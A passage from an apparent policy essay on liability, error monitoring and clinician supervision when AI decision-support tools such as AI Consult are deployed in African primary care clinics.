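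Retinal screening offers an alternative. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". It makes sense when the software does the whole reading and the person holding the camera cannot check it. A nurse with a blind-sweep scanner is in the same position, so a ministry that buys such scanners could reasonably ask for the same terms. Those terms would be harder to agree on for AI Consult, where the officer's notes, her plan and the model's comments all contribute to the decision.

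### Large programmes and missing supervisors

These questions become more urgent as programmes grow. The 1,000-clinic target that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI set for their African programme measures how widely the tools spread, but not how often they are wrong or whether anyone notices the errors.

*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, written partly by Gates Foundation staff, proposes a more demanding standard. It recommends audit trails that let people review and correct decisions, staff assigned to monitor errors and changes in a model's output, and safety results broken down by place, language and gender. Failing any of its five tests "should slow down scale-up". These recommendations are for ministries and funders in general and are not commitments by the programme. A public promise to report harmful advice, failed referrals and time without service at each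 clinic would be a good start.

Many clinical officers in Kenya have no senior colleague to ask, and a nurse who sees 70 patients a day in a rural clinic may go months without anyone reviewing her decisions. Critics who say that AI reduces oversight assume that clinicians already have some. A tool that records each plan, piece of advice and response could give these clinicians more supervision than they have ever had. It could also help a distant supervisor decide which clinic to visit first.

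If 20% of Penda's 1,000 daily visits ended with an unresolved red alert, supervisors who reviewed only those visits would read about 200 notes a day, or 12 or 13 per clinic. One experienced clinician could perhaps cover two or three clinics. That clinician would also need to review a random sample of other visits to find errors the software had missed.

However, a log records only what the worker enters, and staff in Tanzania often completed the electronic form without doing the examinations. Somebody also has to read the log and discuss it with the worker, as the mentors did in the ePOCT+ trials. Paying for this supervision is a separate decision from buying the software, and a ministry short of money may be tempted to use the tool in place of a supervisor.

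AI can also displace informal supervision, such as the second opinions that Penda's staff used to ask colleagues for. Health services could check for this by counting supervisors' visits, calls to senior staff and consultations between colleagues before they introduce the tool and again a year later.
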